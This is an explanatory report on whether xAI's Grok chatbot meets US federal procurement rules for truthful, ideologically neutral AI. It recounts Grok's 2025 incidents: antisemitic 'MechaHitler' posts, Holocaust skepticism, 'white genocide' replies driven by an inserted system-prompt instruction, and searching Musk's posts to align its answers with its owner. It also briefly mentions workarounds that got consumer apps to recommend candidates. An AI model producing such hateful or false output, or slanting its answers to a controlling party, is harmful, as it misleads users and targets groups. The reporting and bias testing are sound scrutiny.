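# Grok and the US federal rule that government AI be ideologically neutral

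## What does the federal neutrality standard require of a chatbot?

Since July 2025, US federal agencies have had instructions to buy only AI models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One model on offer to them is Grok, a chatbot that its maker has marketed as an alternative to "woke" AI. Whether Grok fits the rule depends on the rule's wording, though a product marketed on its outlook seems an odd match for a neutrality requirement.

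Grok is made by xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded and that has been part of his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. Like ChatGPT, it runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on vast amounts of text and writes answers to users' prompts. Developers shape those answers partly through training and partly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that apply before any user's question. Retraining is slow and expensive, but a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, which can change the political slant of a chatbot's answers without changing the model itself.

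### The two principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025, the same month Grok posted praise of Hitler. Under the order, agency heads may buy only LLMs developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order does not regulate the private market.

Truth-seeking, the simpler principle, requires an LLM to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The LLM must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. These requirements apply to the model's output, so an answer that names the wrong winner of an election violates the principle whether the cause was bad training data or deliberate tampering by an engineer.

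The federal standard covers ideological neutrality in two sentences. One requires the model to be a neutral tool that takes no party's side and does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under the other, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the judgments are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

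Because the ban covers only what developers do "intentionally", it is much harder to apply than the truth-seeking rule. An LLM can pick up a political slant from its training text without anyone intending it, and that would not breach the ban. To prove a breach, an agency would need to know what the developer did and why, but the developer holds most of the evidence, such as system prompts, instructions to the people who rate answers during training, and internal messages.

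The ban has two exceptions, one for judgments the user prompts and one for judgments that are "readily accessible" to the user. The first is common sense, since a developer is not at fault when a user asks for a speech in favor of lower taxes and the model writes one. The order does not define "readily accessible". The best clue is Trump's instruction to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out the order, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. On that reading, a developer could write a political instruction into a system prompt, publish the prompt, and comply with the ban. But the demand for a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool has no such exception, and the order does not explain how the two sentences fit together.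 This matters for a chatbot with an advertised outlook, because advertising is a kind of openness but hardly tells a user which judgment shaped a particular answer.

The order also says that new LLM contracts must require compliance with the principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor has not complied after a reasonable time to fix the problem, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service. The order states, as such orders usually do, that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

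### What agencies have to ask for

OMB had 120 days to turn the principles into guidance and took three weeks longer. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025. The memorandum requires an agency that buys an LLM to get enough information from the vendor to determine whether the model complies. It specifies the minimum information the agency must get and additional information that is optional.

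For the minimum, an agency must request four things in every solicitation:

- An acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out proper and improper uses of the model.
- A model, system or data card, which is a summary document that often covers how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests.
- Resources for end users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
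- A way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

None of these four items has to include a test for political bias, so a vendor could provide all of them and the agency could still know little about how the model answers questions about abortion or gun control.

An agency could use optional disclosures from the vendor to find out whether a model leans politically. Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency "may decide" that it needs this additional information, and Vought suggested that public-facing models might call for it. The disclosures can include the system prompt, especially any instructions for handling information that is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. They can also include the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations. Vought's example of a method is paired prompts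 on political topics. A tester gives the model the same request twice with the political side switched, such as a poem praising a Republican senator and then one praising a Democrat, and compares the results. If the model readily writes one poem but refuses the other or adds many caveats to it, that is evidence of a lean.

An agency can also ask about content filters, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs), training done abroad, and changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Many agencies buy AI through resellers, and Vought conceded that the information they get in those cases depends on how much the original developer cooperates.

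M-26-04 does not require agencies to ask to see a chatbot's system prompt, even though the system prompt is among the most likely places for a developer to put a political instruction.

Once a model is in use, agencies must give their staff a process for reporting outputs that violate the principles. Vought also told agencies to make the disclosure requirements "material to eligibility and payment", legal wording that helps an agency terminate a contract for default. He had in mind a vendor that "refuses to take corrective action" after the agency has identified a fault. If a vendor's chatbot produces something appalling, but the vendor apologizes and fixes the system prompt the same week, the agency doesn't have the ground for termination that M-26-04 describes.

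M-26-04 sets no minimum score for a model and no maximum number of violations, and it names no laboratory or office to do the testing. Each agency makes its own judgment, largely from documents that the vendor wrote, and two agencies could disagree about the same model. Vought also excluded agencies' work on general standards for measuring AI from the memorandum's scope.

Agencies may set stricter rules than OMB's minimum, and the Department of Energy has gone well beyond it. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, contains a clause that requires contractors to run documented bias tests, with paired prompts where feasible, and to check every year that the system still complies. On request, they must describe any system prompts that materially affect the model's behavior.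 The clause also defines neutrality differently from OMB, requiring that a model, in its default behavior, not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". An official could make a case under that wording by showing that a model leans, without proving that anyone intended it to. The contractor would then have a period to correct the fault before the department withholds payment or takes other steps. The letter does not yet cover the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories.

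### Where the requirements stop

M-26-04's requirements do not apply to national security systems, a legal category of military and intelligence computer systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow them there as far as practicable. The requirements also do not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own paperwork. Vought asked agencies only to do some checking of their own before using models they get under a free, open-source license.

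The requirements apply to solicitations and orders that agencies issue after December 11, 2025. Agencies should add the terms to older contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend the contract. A contract from the summer or autumn of 2025 could therefore run for its whole initial period without neutrality terms. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

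### The example of DEI

Trump's order gave DEI as its example of an ideological dogma. When Vought restated the principle in M-26-04, he kept the sentence but cut the words "such as DEI". The tone changed more generally too. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, the guidance uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, was drafting a standard AI clause for its contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restored the example, barring manipulation in favor of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The draft kept the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments but left out both exceptions, so publishing a slanted system prompt would no longer have been a defense. The draft was softer in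 one respect, since contractors had only to make "commercial efforts" to comply.

Other parts of the March draft would have given officials tools that M-26-04 lacks. The government could have tested a model at any time with its own undisclosed benchmarks, looking for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Contractors would have had to report within seven days any change that materially increased bias in the model's output. On request, they would also have had to hand over documentation of known biases, including those from "commercial, political, or personal considerations", a phrase that seems meant to cover the opinions of a company's owner.

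In June GSA published a revision that once again did not mention DEI. The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) found that the new draft was stricter only in its neutrality terms. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, with no mention of commercial efforts, and GSA listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the revision also gave contractors some protection, since they would owe decommissioning costs only if they failed to fix a problem after specific written notice.

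On a plain reading, naming DEI as an example makes no legal difference to a model that critics accuse of leaning right. "Such as" introduces an illustration, so the sentence covers right-wing dogmas with or without the example. But officials have a lot of discretion under this standard, and an example can influence what they look for. The order's preamble lists DEI among the "most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies at issue, and all three of its cases of AI gone wrong are of a kind that conservatives complain about, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar when the guidance came out, had said that the order was mainly aimed at DEI, Axios reported. An official who shared that focus could check a model for progressive slant, find none and stop there. M-26-04 omits the example, so its wording doesn't suggest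 that one side's dogmas matter more, but the memo is subordinate to the order, and OMB could not delete the example there.

### What became of the GSA clause

Comments on the June draft closed on August 3, 2026. That day EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other organizations in urging GSA to drop the "unbiased AI" terms altogether. GSA dropped much of that language. It announced the final clause on September 28 as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause went into force on October 19, according to the law firm Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*.

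GSA's AI acquisition policy for new contracts no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to build and configure an LLM that puts "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and acknowledges uncertainty (K. Sophie Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). This is roughly a weaker form of the truth-seeking principle. The government may still run automated checks for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director said she could not pin down, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. Contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", though GSA cut the list of those principles. They must also still report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The government can now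 suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem.

The clause applies first to new contracts, though contracting officers may choose to add it to existing ones. GSA planned to add it on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalog of standing contracts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

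GSA's final clause requires less than the order does. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the clause with "Hallelujah" but told Will that GSA can do only so much while the order stands. The order still calls for contract terms requiring the LLM to comply with both principles, while GSA's clause now requires only reasonable efforts at accuracy and some paperwork on request. An agency that buys a chatbot with GSA's clause and nothing else may have a contract with no express term against building a political slant into the model, even though the order forbids it.

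## What did Grok do in 2025, and what caused it?

Trump's order bans only the political judgments that a developer encodes intentionally, so the reason a chatbot gave a bad answer matters as well as the answer. Grok gave many bad answers in 2025, some of them because someone at xAI had instructed it to answer in roughly that way. Others resulted from instructions whose effects xAI seems not to have foreseen, and one odd habit apparently arose without any instruction.

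### An alternative to "woke" AI

Musk described something like Grok in April 2023, when he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe" and worried that ChatGPT was learning to be "politically correct", according to Wikipedia's *Grok (chatbot)*. xAI launched Grok that November and promised "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", according to the Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. In February 2025 the company advertised a new version, Grok 3, as "maximally truth-seeking", the journalism review CJR reported.

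Musk was still pitching Grok in much the same way in February 2026, when he called it the only "unwoke" AI and its latest version "BASED", internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without apology. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*, in one of the comparisons he used, Grok answered "No" when a user asked whether the United States is on "stolen land", while some rivals called the question complex.

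A chatbot can be both truth-seeking and anti-woke only when the facts support anti-woke views. These goals conflicted in June 2025, when Grok told users that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk called this "objectively false" and wrote that Grok was "parroting legacy media. Working on it", according to Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk’s Grok* (2025).

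Later that month he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found that many of the replies were false. One claimed that secondhand smoke isn't real, and another that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. If xAI trained on replies like these without checking them, it made the model less truthful.

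### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

In February 2025, when users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, its displayed reasoning included an instruction from its system prompt to ignore sources that named Musk or Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. He also said Musk had no part in it and xAI removed the line once users pointed it out.

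The next case was far more visible because it happened in the public replies Grok posts when X users tag @grok under a post. On May 14, Grok started answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of an organized racial killing campaign. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that Grok did this when a baseball podcast asked about a shortstop's statistics and when other users asked about a basketball team's roster.

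A typical reply called the claim "highly debated" and went through the arguments about farm attacks. The reply Czopek quotes also mentioned that South African courts had rejected the narrative, so Grok didn't always endorse it. But "highly debated" was still misleading, since there is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organized such killings.

The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI took more than a day to explain. It said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing prompts without review, and monitor the bot around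 the clock.

xAI never said who made the change or what the new text was. Grok claimed that xAI had told it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" even when a question had nothing to do with it. That account is not reliable, because LLMs often make things up, as DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* pointed out.

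By xAI's own account, someone with access deliberately added a political instruction to the prompt. The bizarre baseball answers seem to have resulted from that person's bad drafting. We don't know whether anyone senior wanted the change. Musk was promoting the same claim around that time, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't establish who added the instruction.

In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI did not say whether the May 14 change was responsible.

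### The antisemitic posts of July 8

On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over that weekend xAI added two lines to Grok's published prompt, instructing it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated".

Grok's answers moved to the right almost at once. Fortune (2025) quoted one that referred to "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for remaking the federal government. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* (2025) reported that Grok now seemed to condone a slur for people with intellectual disabilities that it had condemned a month earlier, and that its tone about Jewish people in Hollywood had changed.

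Grok's posts got much worse on Tuesday, July 8. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had described children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". In its replies, Grok linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and repeated a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best at dealing with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Another user asked why, and Grok described rounding people up and putting them in camps as effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

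xAI apologized late that Friday for "horrific behavior" and gave a fairly detailed explanation. According to xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th, 2025*, engineers changed some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The code ran before the language model did, and the change accidentally attached a set of old, retired instructions to the bot's prompt. These were live for 16 hours, until xAI switched @grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. The company said that the underlying model was not the cause and that its other Grok services were unaffected.

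To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the prompt and watched how the answers changed. It blamed three of the retired lines:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response".
- It should reply "just like a human", be engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

When a user tags @grok, the model gets the earlier posts in the thread along with its instructions. If those posts are hateful, a model told to reflect their tone is being told to sound hateful. xAI found that the lines led Grok to prioritize agreeing with the thread over refusing an "unsavory" request, and being engaging over what the company called Grok's core values. The ban on repeating information probably made this worse, since a reply that has to match a hateful post and add something new will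 tend to go further than the post did. Grok's own replies then became part of the thread, and xAI said the bot reinforced whatever leanings users had already triggered there.

On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He was partly right, because trolls did bait Grok, sometimes with obviously leading questions. But Grok was also following xAI's own instructions, which told it to match its users. Users also didn't supply all of the content. The question about a 20th-century figure did not name Hitler, and in some cases Grok made Nazi references without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

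xAI's claim that the model itself was not at fault is harder to judge. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories. A model with different training might not have produced such posts when given the same three lines. An expert interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought the training data could have become more hateful over time but said that no one could be sure without seeing it. A gradual change in the data also wouldn't explain why Grok's posts changed overnight. The prompt better explains the timing, but the training data may have affected how bad the posts were.

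Grok's praise of Hitler on July 8 looks like the result of carelessness. Nobody seems to have wanted it, and xAI says the old instructions came back by accident. But someone at xAI had deliberately written those instructions for Grok, and the one about offending the politically correct echoed Musk's sales pitch for the chatbot.

### What xAI removed and what it kept

xAI said it had deleted the retired instructions, rebuilt the system around them, and rerun the threads that had set Grok off to check that it now behaved. It also promised more monitoring and more checks before releases.

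The prompts that xAI published did little to explain what had happened. xAI had started publishing them in May so that outsiders could check them. On the evening of July 8, it removed the "politically incorrect" line from GitHub, as TechYes reported, and many people assumed that this line had caused the problem. But it was not among the three lines that xAI blamed three days later. The software developer Simon Willison looked for the line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct and found that it had never appeared in the published prompts. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) called xAI's manual publishing process "clearly not adequate for the job".

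The "politically incorrect" line soon came back. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quoted a revised prompt that still encouraged such claims, provided they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Another new line let Grok ignore a user who tried to force a partisan answer or a particular format on a political question. Reports from the following days conflict. Business Ghana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4’s problematic responses* reported that the permission to be politically incorrect had disappeared in mid-July, but MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in the prompts on GitHub. Both could be correct, because the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, holds prompts for the chat assistant as well as the @grok bot.

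### Why did Grok look up Musk's opinions?

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the Hitler posts. Grok 4 displays a summary of its reasoning, and within two days users saw it searching for Musk's views on contested subjects. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch got similar results on several other controversial topics.

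Willison (2025) published a complete example in *Grok*. When he asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and demanded a one-word answer, Grok replied "Israel". Before answering, Grok wrote in its reasoning summary that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth". It then searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict and searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was checking whether his views "guide the answer".

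Willison doubted that xAI had used the system prompt to make Grok consult Musk's views. Grok readily repeated its prompt when he asked, and the text included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy but didn't mention consulting Musk. The instructions for its search tool didn't mention him either. The behavior also varied more than it probably would have under a standing instruction. For another user who asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

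Willison's best guess was that the prompt identified the model as Grok, built by xAI, and that its training data included the fact that Musk owned xAI. On this account, the model had no opinion of its own to give when asked for one, so it searched for Musk's. Willison thought there was "a good chance" that nobody had intended this. He had good evidence about the prompt, but it can't rule out training as a cause, because xAI could have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk without leaving any trace in the instructions.

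On July 15 xAI gave nearly the same explanation, writing that the model "reasons that as an AI it doesn't have an opinion" and then searches for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". A similar fault had led Grok 4 to keep using the name "MechaHitler". It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral posts about the previous week's events.

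xAI changed the prompts again. Answers now had to come from Grok's own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Willison (2025), in *xAI*, also found a new instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity or preferences. A comment in the prompt conceded that taking opinions from the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025). The promise suggests that xAI, too, located the problem in the model. Of everything Grok did that summer, this habit looked the most like a plot and has the weakest evidence of one.

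### Deliberate changes to Grok's politics

The best evidence of deliberate design comes from edits that caused no scandal. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization and got the answer "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reported that the answer afterwards was low fertility rates, a favorite concern of Musk's.

The New York Times tested whether this was part of a pattern. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, through xAI's developer interface. To isolate the effect of the prompts, each time they included a system prompt that xAI had used between May and July 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives an example on a subject where Musk had promised to correct Grok. Asked whether the left or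 the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its May prompt declined to say without "neutral statistics", but with the July 6 prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By July 11 the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mainly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). So xAI could shift Grok's politics quickly but not very precisely. A business version that ran without these prompts gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This is strong evidence that the public Grok's slant that summer came from xAI's editing and not only from the training data.

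Newer evidence suggests another way Grok can produce partisan answers. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told it to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, while an OpenAI model chose the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used the developer interface. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the consumer apps declined to choose, but that Parikh got recommendations from them with simple workarounds.

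The study tested one version of Grok at one time, so it can't show whether Grok has moved further right since 2025, but it offers some evidence about why Grok leans right. Grok searched the web before it answered, and its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reported that without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Much of the lean seems to depend on what Grok looks up, and a model can favor certain sources even if its prompt names no party. But the researchers also found extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some Grok requests, so xAI's own text may account for part of the result.

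## Does Grok meet the standard?

Grok's conduct in 2025 looks worst under the truth-seeking principle, because a false answer counts against a model whatever caused it. The ban on encoded ideology is harder to apply, even to some of Grok's most offensive posts.

The 2025 incidents are evidence of whether a model that xAI builds and runs this way can satisfy the two principles. They could not have breached a neutrality term in a contract, because they all happened before Trump signed the order.

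### Truth-seeking

Grok's reply that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis murdered six million Jews failed the truth-seeking principle on any reasonable reading. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty would not excuse the reply, because that duty applies only where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and historians have no such uncertainty about the Holocaust. Grok's description of "white genocide" in South Africa as "highly debated" was the same kind of mistake. The baseball replies are a simpler failure, because they discussed South African politics when users had asked for a player's statistics.

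The principle covers only prompts "seeking factual information or analysis", so it may not apply to part of the July 8 exchange. A troll who asks which historical figure would best deal with "anti-white" activists is not really seeking facts.

It is also unclear how many false answers would disqualify a model. Every LLM makes mistakes, so if one were enough, agencies couldn't buy any LLM. The White House seems to have foreseen this, since the order told OMB to "account for technical limitations". That allowance covers a wrong date in an answer about the Civil War, but not a false answer that follows from a developer's instruction, because the model could have done better without the instruction.

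### What did xAI intend?

The May 2025 instruction about South Africa is the clearest case of encoded ideology, since someone added it to the prompt on purpose. xAI would argue that the person broke company policy, so the developer itself didn't intend the change. The order doesn't specify whose intent counts. But if an employee's intent doesn't count, any company could escape the ban by blaming a rogue employee. xAI blamed unauthorized changes twice between February and May.

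xAI has less room to argue about the switch to low fertility as the greatest threat to Western civilization, since Musk himself had promised to change Grok's answer. xAI could still invoke the exception for judgments that the user prompts, because a user who asks for the greatest threat is asking for a judgment. That seems weak to the point of emptying the rule. The user didn't ask for Musk's judgment, and if the exception covered every answer to an opinion question, the ban would apply to almost nothing.

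The Hitler posts were the worst thing Grok did that year, but they probably don't breach the ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments, because they were apparently an unwanted side effect of xAI's instructions. An agency could argue that the line in the prompt about offending the politically correct was itself an ideological judgment, but the breach would then be that one fairly mild sentence rather than the posts it led to.

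There is even less evidence that xAI intended Grok 4 to search for Musk's opinions. Willison found no instruction to do so, and unless xAI rewarded such answers in training, it encoded nothing. That defense would be weaker for a later model. xAI acknowledged the behavior on July 15, 2025, so it could hardly claim to be surprised if a later model did the same thing for a federal employee.

Grok does much worse under the other sentence of the neutrality principle, which requires a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool and omits the word "intentionally". A chatbot isn't neutral if it praises Hitler or checks its owner's posts before taking a side in a war. xAI could reply that the sentence is about tools that "manipulate" responses in favor of a dogma and that manipulation implies a purpose, a point the order doesn't settle.

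### Is a published prompt "readily accessible"?

xAI has another possible defense, which is that it publishes its system prompts, so any slant in them might count as "readily accessible" to the user. For July 8 this fails on the facts, because the line about offending the politically correct had never appeared in the prompts that xAI published.

The defense might work for the two lines xAI did publish that weekend, but only on a generous reading. A federal employee would have to know about the GitHub page, find the right file, and work out how "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" affects an answer about taxes. The New York Times needed a systematic test to measure that effect.

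The exception more plausibly covers Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, because the model displayed them in its reasoning summary, where users discovered them.

### Does a withdrawn version count?

xAI switched off the faulty bot within a day, and the government buys something different. The July 8 posts came from the @grok account on X, the day before xAI released Grok 4. GSA's deal that September covered Grok 4 and a cheaper version, Grok 4 Fast, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. In late November 2026 GSA's *Buy SI* page (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI) still listed a product called Grok for Government Teams.

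An agency that connects to Grok through the developer interface can write its own system prompt instead of using the one from X. It still may not control every instruction Grok receives, since the Convovo researchers found hidden extra instructions in some of their Grok requests. An agency that buys a ready-made chat product presumably depends more on xAI's prompt.

The July posts are therefore poor evidence of what Grok would write for a federal employee today, but better evidence about xAI as a supplier. Three times between February and July 2025, a change to Grok's instructions reached the public before anyone at the company stopped it. That seems relevant to an order that limits agencies to LLMs "developed in accordance with" its principles. It is much less relevant to ending a contract under M-26-04, because xAI corrected the fault each time. Vought suggested in a footnote that agencies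 consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components to a model. Because Grok changes so often, updated disclosures may be more useful than a single check before purchase.

### Measuring Grok's slant

The incidents can't show how Grok usually answers political questions. The best-known comparison of chatbots' usual answers to such questions comes from Anthropic, a competitor that makes the chatbot Claude. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes an automated test of six models, including Grok 4, with thousands of prompts.

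Anthropic used paired prompts, the method M-26-04 gives as an example. In a pair described in eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt calls for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other for an argument that it weakens healthcare. A Claude model then scored each pair of answers for even-handedness. Anthropic also measured how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused to answer.

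Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic had a reason to publish the results, since it was promoting its neutrality during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) pointed out. But it had no obvious reason to inflate Grok's score, which makes that score more credible.

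The choice of grader is a bigger worry. Anthropic checked this choice by having GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only said that the issue was complex. Anthropic also conceded that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

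A score of 96% is compatible with the Hitler posts. A model does well on the healthcare pair by giving each side what it asks for, but the same willingness to comply can make its answers to trolls worse. On July 8, Grok gave trolls in a hateful thread what they asked for, following retired xAI instructions to match their tone. Rare outbursts also barely affect an average. A model that handled 999 pairs perfectly and praised Hitler in the thousandth would still score 99.9%.

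Average scores left out a good deal in another test of Grok 4, from mid-2025. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* comes from Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI models and so had an interest in promoting its tools. It gave four models 2,500 political statements and told them to agree or disagree in one sentence, without hedging. Another model rated each answer from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing), with 0.5 as the center. Answers at either end of the scale counted as "extreme."

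| Model | Average score | Extreme answers | Centrist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.745 | 30.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.718 | 57.8% | 5.5% |
| Grok 4 | 0.655 | 67.9% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.646 | 38.7% | 16.1% |

Grok's average score was left of center and about as moderate as Claude's, but it combined strong answers from both ends of the scale. Grok strongly agreed that corporate tax rates should be lower, which scored 0, and that companies should share profits with workers, which scored 1. Those two answers average 0.5, the center of the scale. The ban on hedging probably exaggerated the effect, as Promptfoo acknowledged, but all four models had the same instruction and Grok still gave the most extreme answers.

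Promptfoo's scale runs from right to left, so when Grok's average fell to 0.514 on questions about Musk's companies, its answers were further right, whether or not they criticized Tesla. Promptfoo also concluded from this drop that Grok is harsher on Musk's companies than its rivals are, but the score doesn't measure criticism. If anything, one would expect right-leaning answers about a big company to be friendlier.

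An agency may not be able to rely on its own neutral system prompt to correct any slant in Grok. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different prompting techniques could shift several models' political stances, and found that the stances of Grok-3-mini, a small older version, were the most persistent. The larger models may be easier to steer, since xAI's own prompt edits clearly shifted Grok's answers in the Times test.

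The Anthropic and Promptfoo results also date from 2025, and Convovo's October 2026 study found a strong Republican lean in a newer version, Grok 4.7. This may be consistent with the earlier scores, because much of the lean seemed to come from what Grok looked up online. But an agency that turns on web search could get a more partisan Grok than it would expect from the 2025 scores.

### What government reviewers found

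GSA began testing Grok in the summer of 2025, before OMB had issued its guidance. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described a plan to run the model without a system prompt, then with one, and then with a "negative system prompt", according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*. The tests covered hate speech and resistance to attack. Varying the system prompt was a sensible way to test Grok, since bad prompts had caused most of its public failures.

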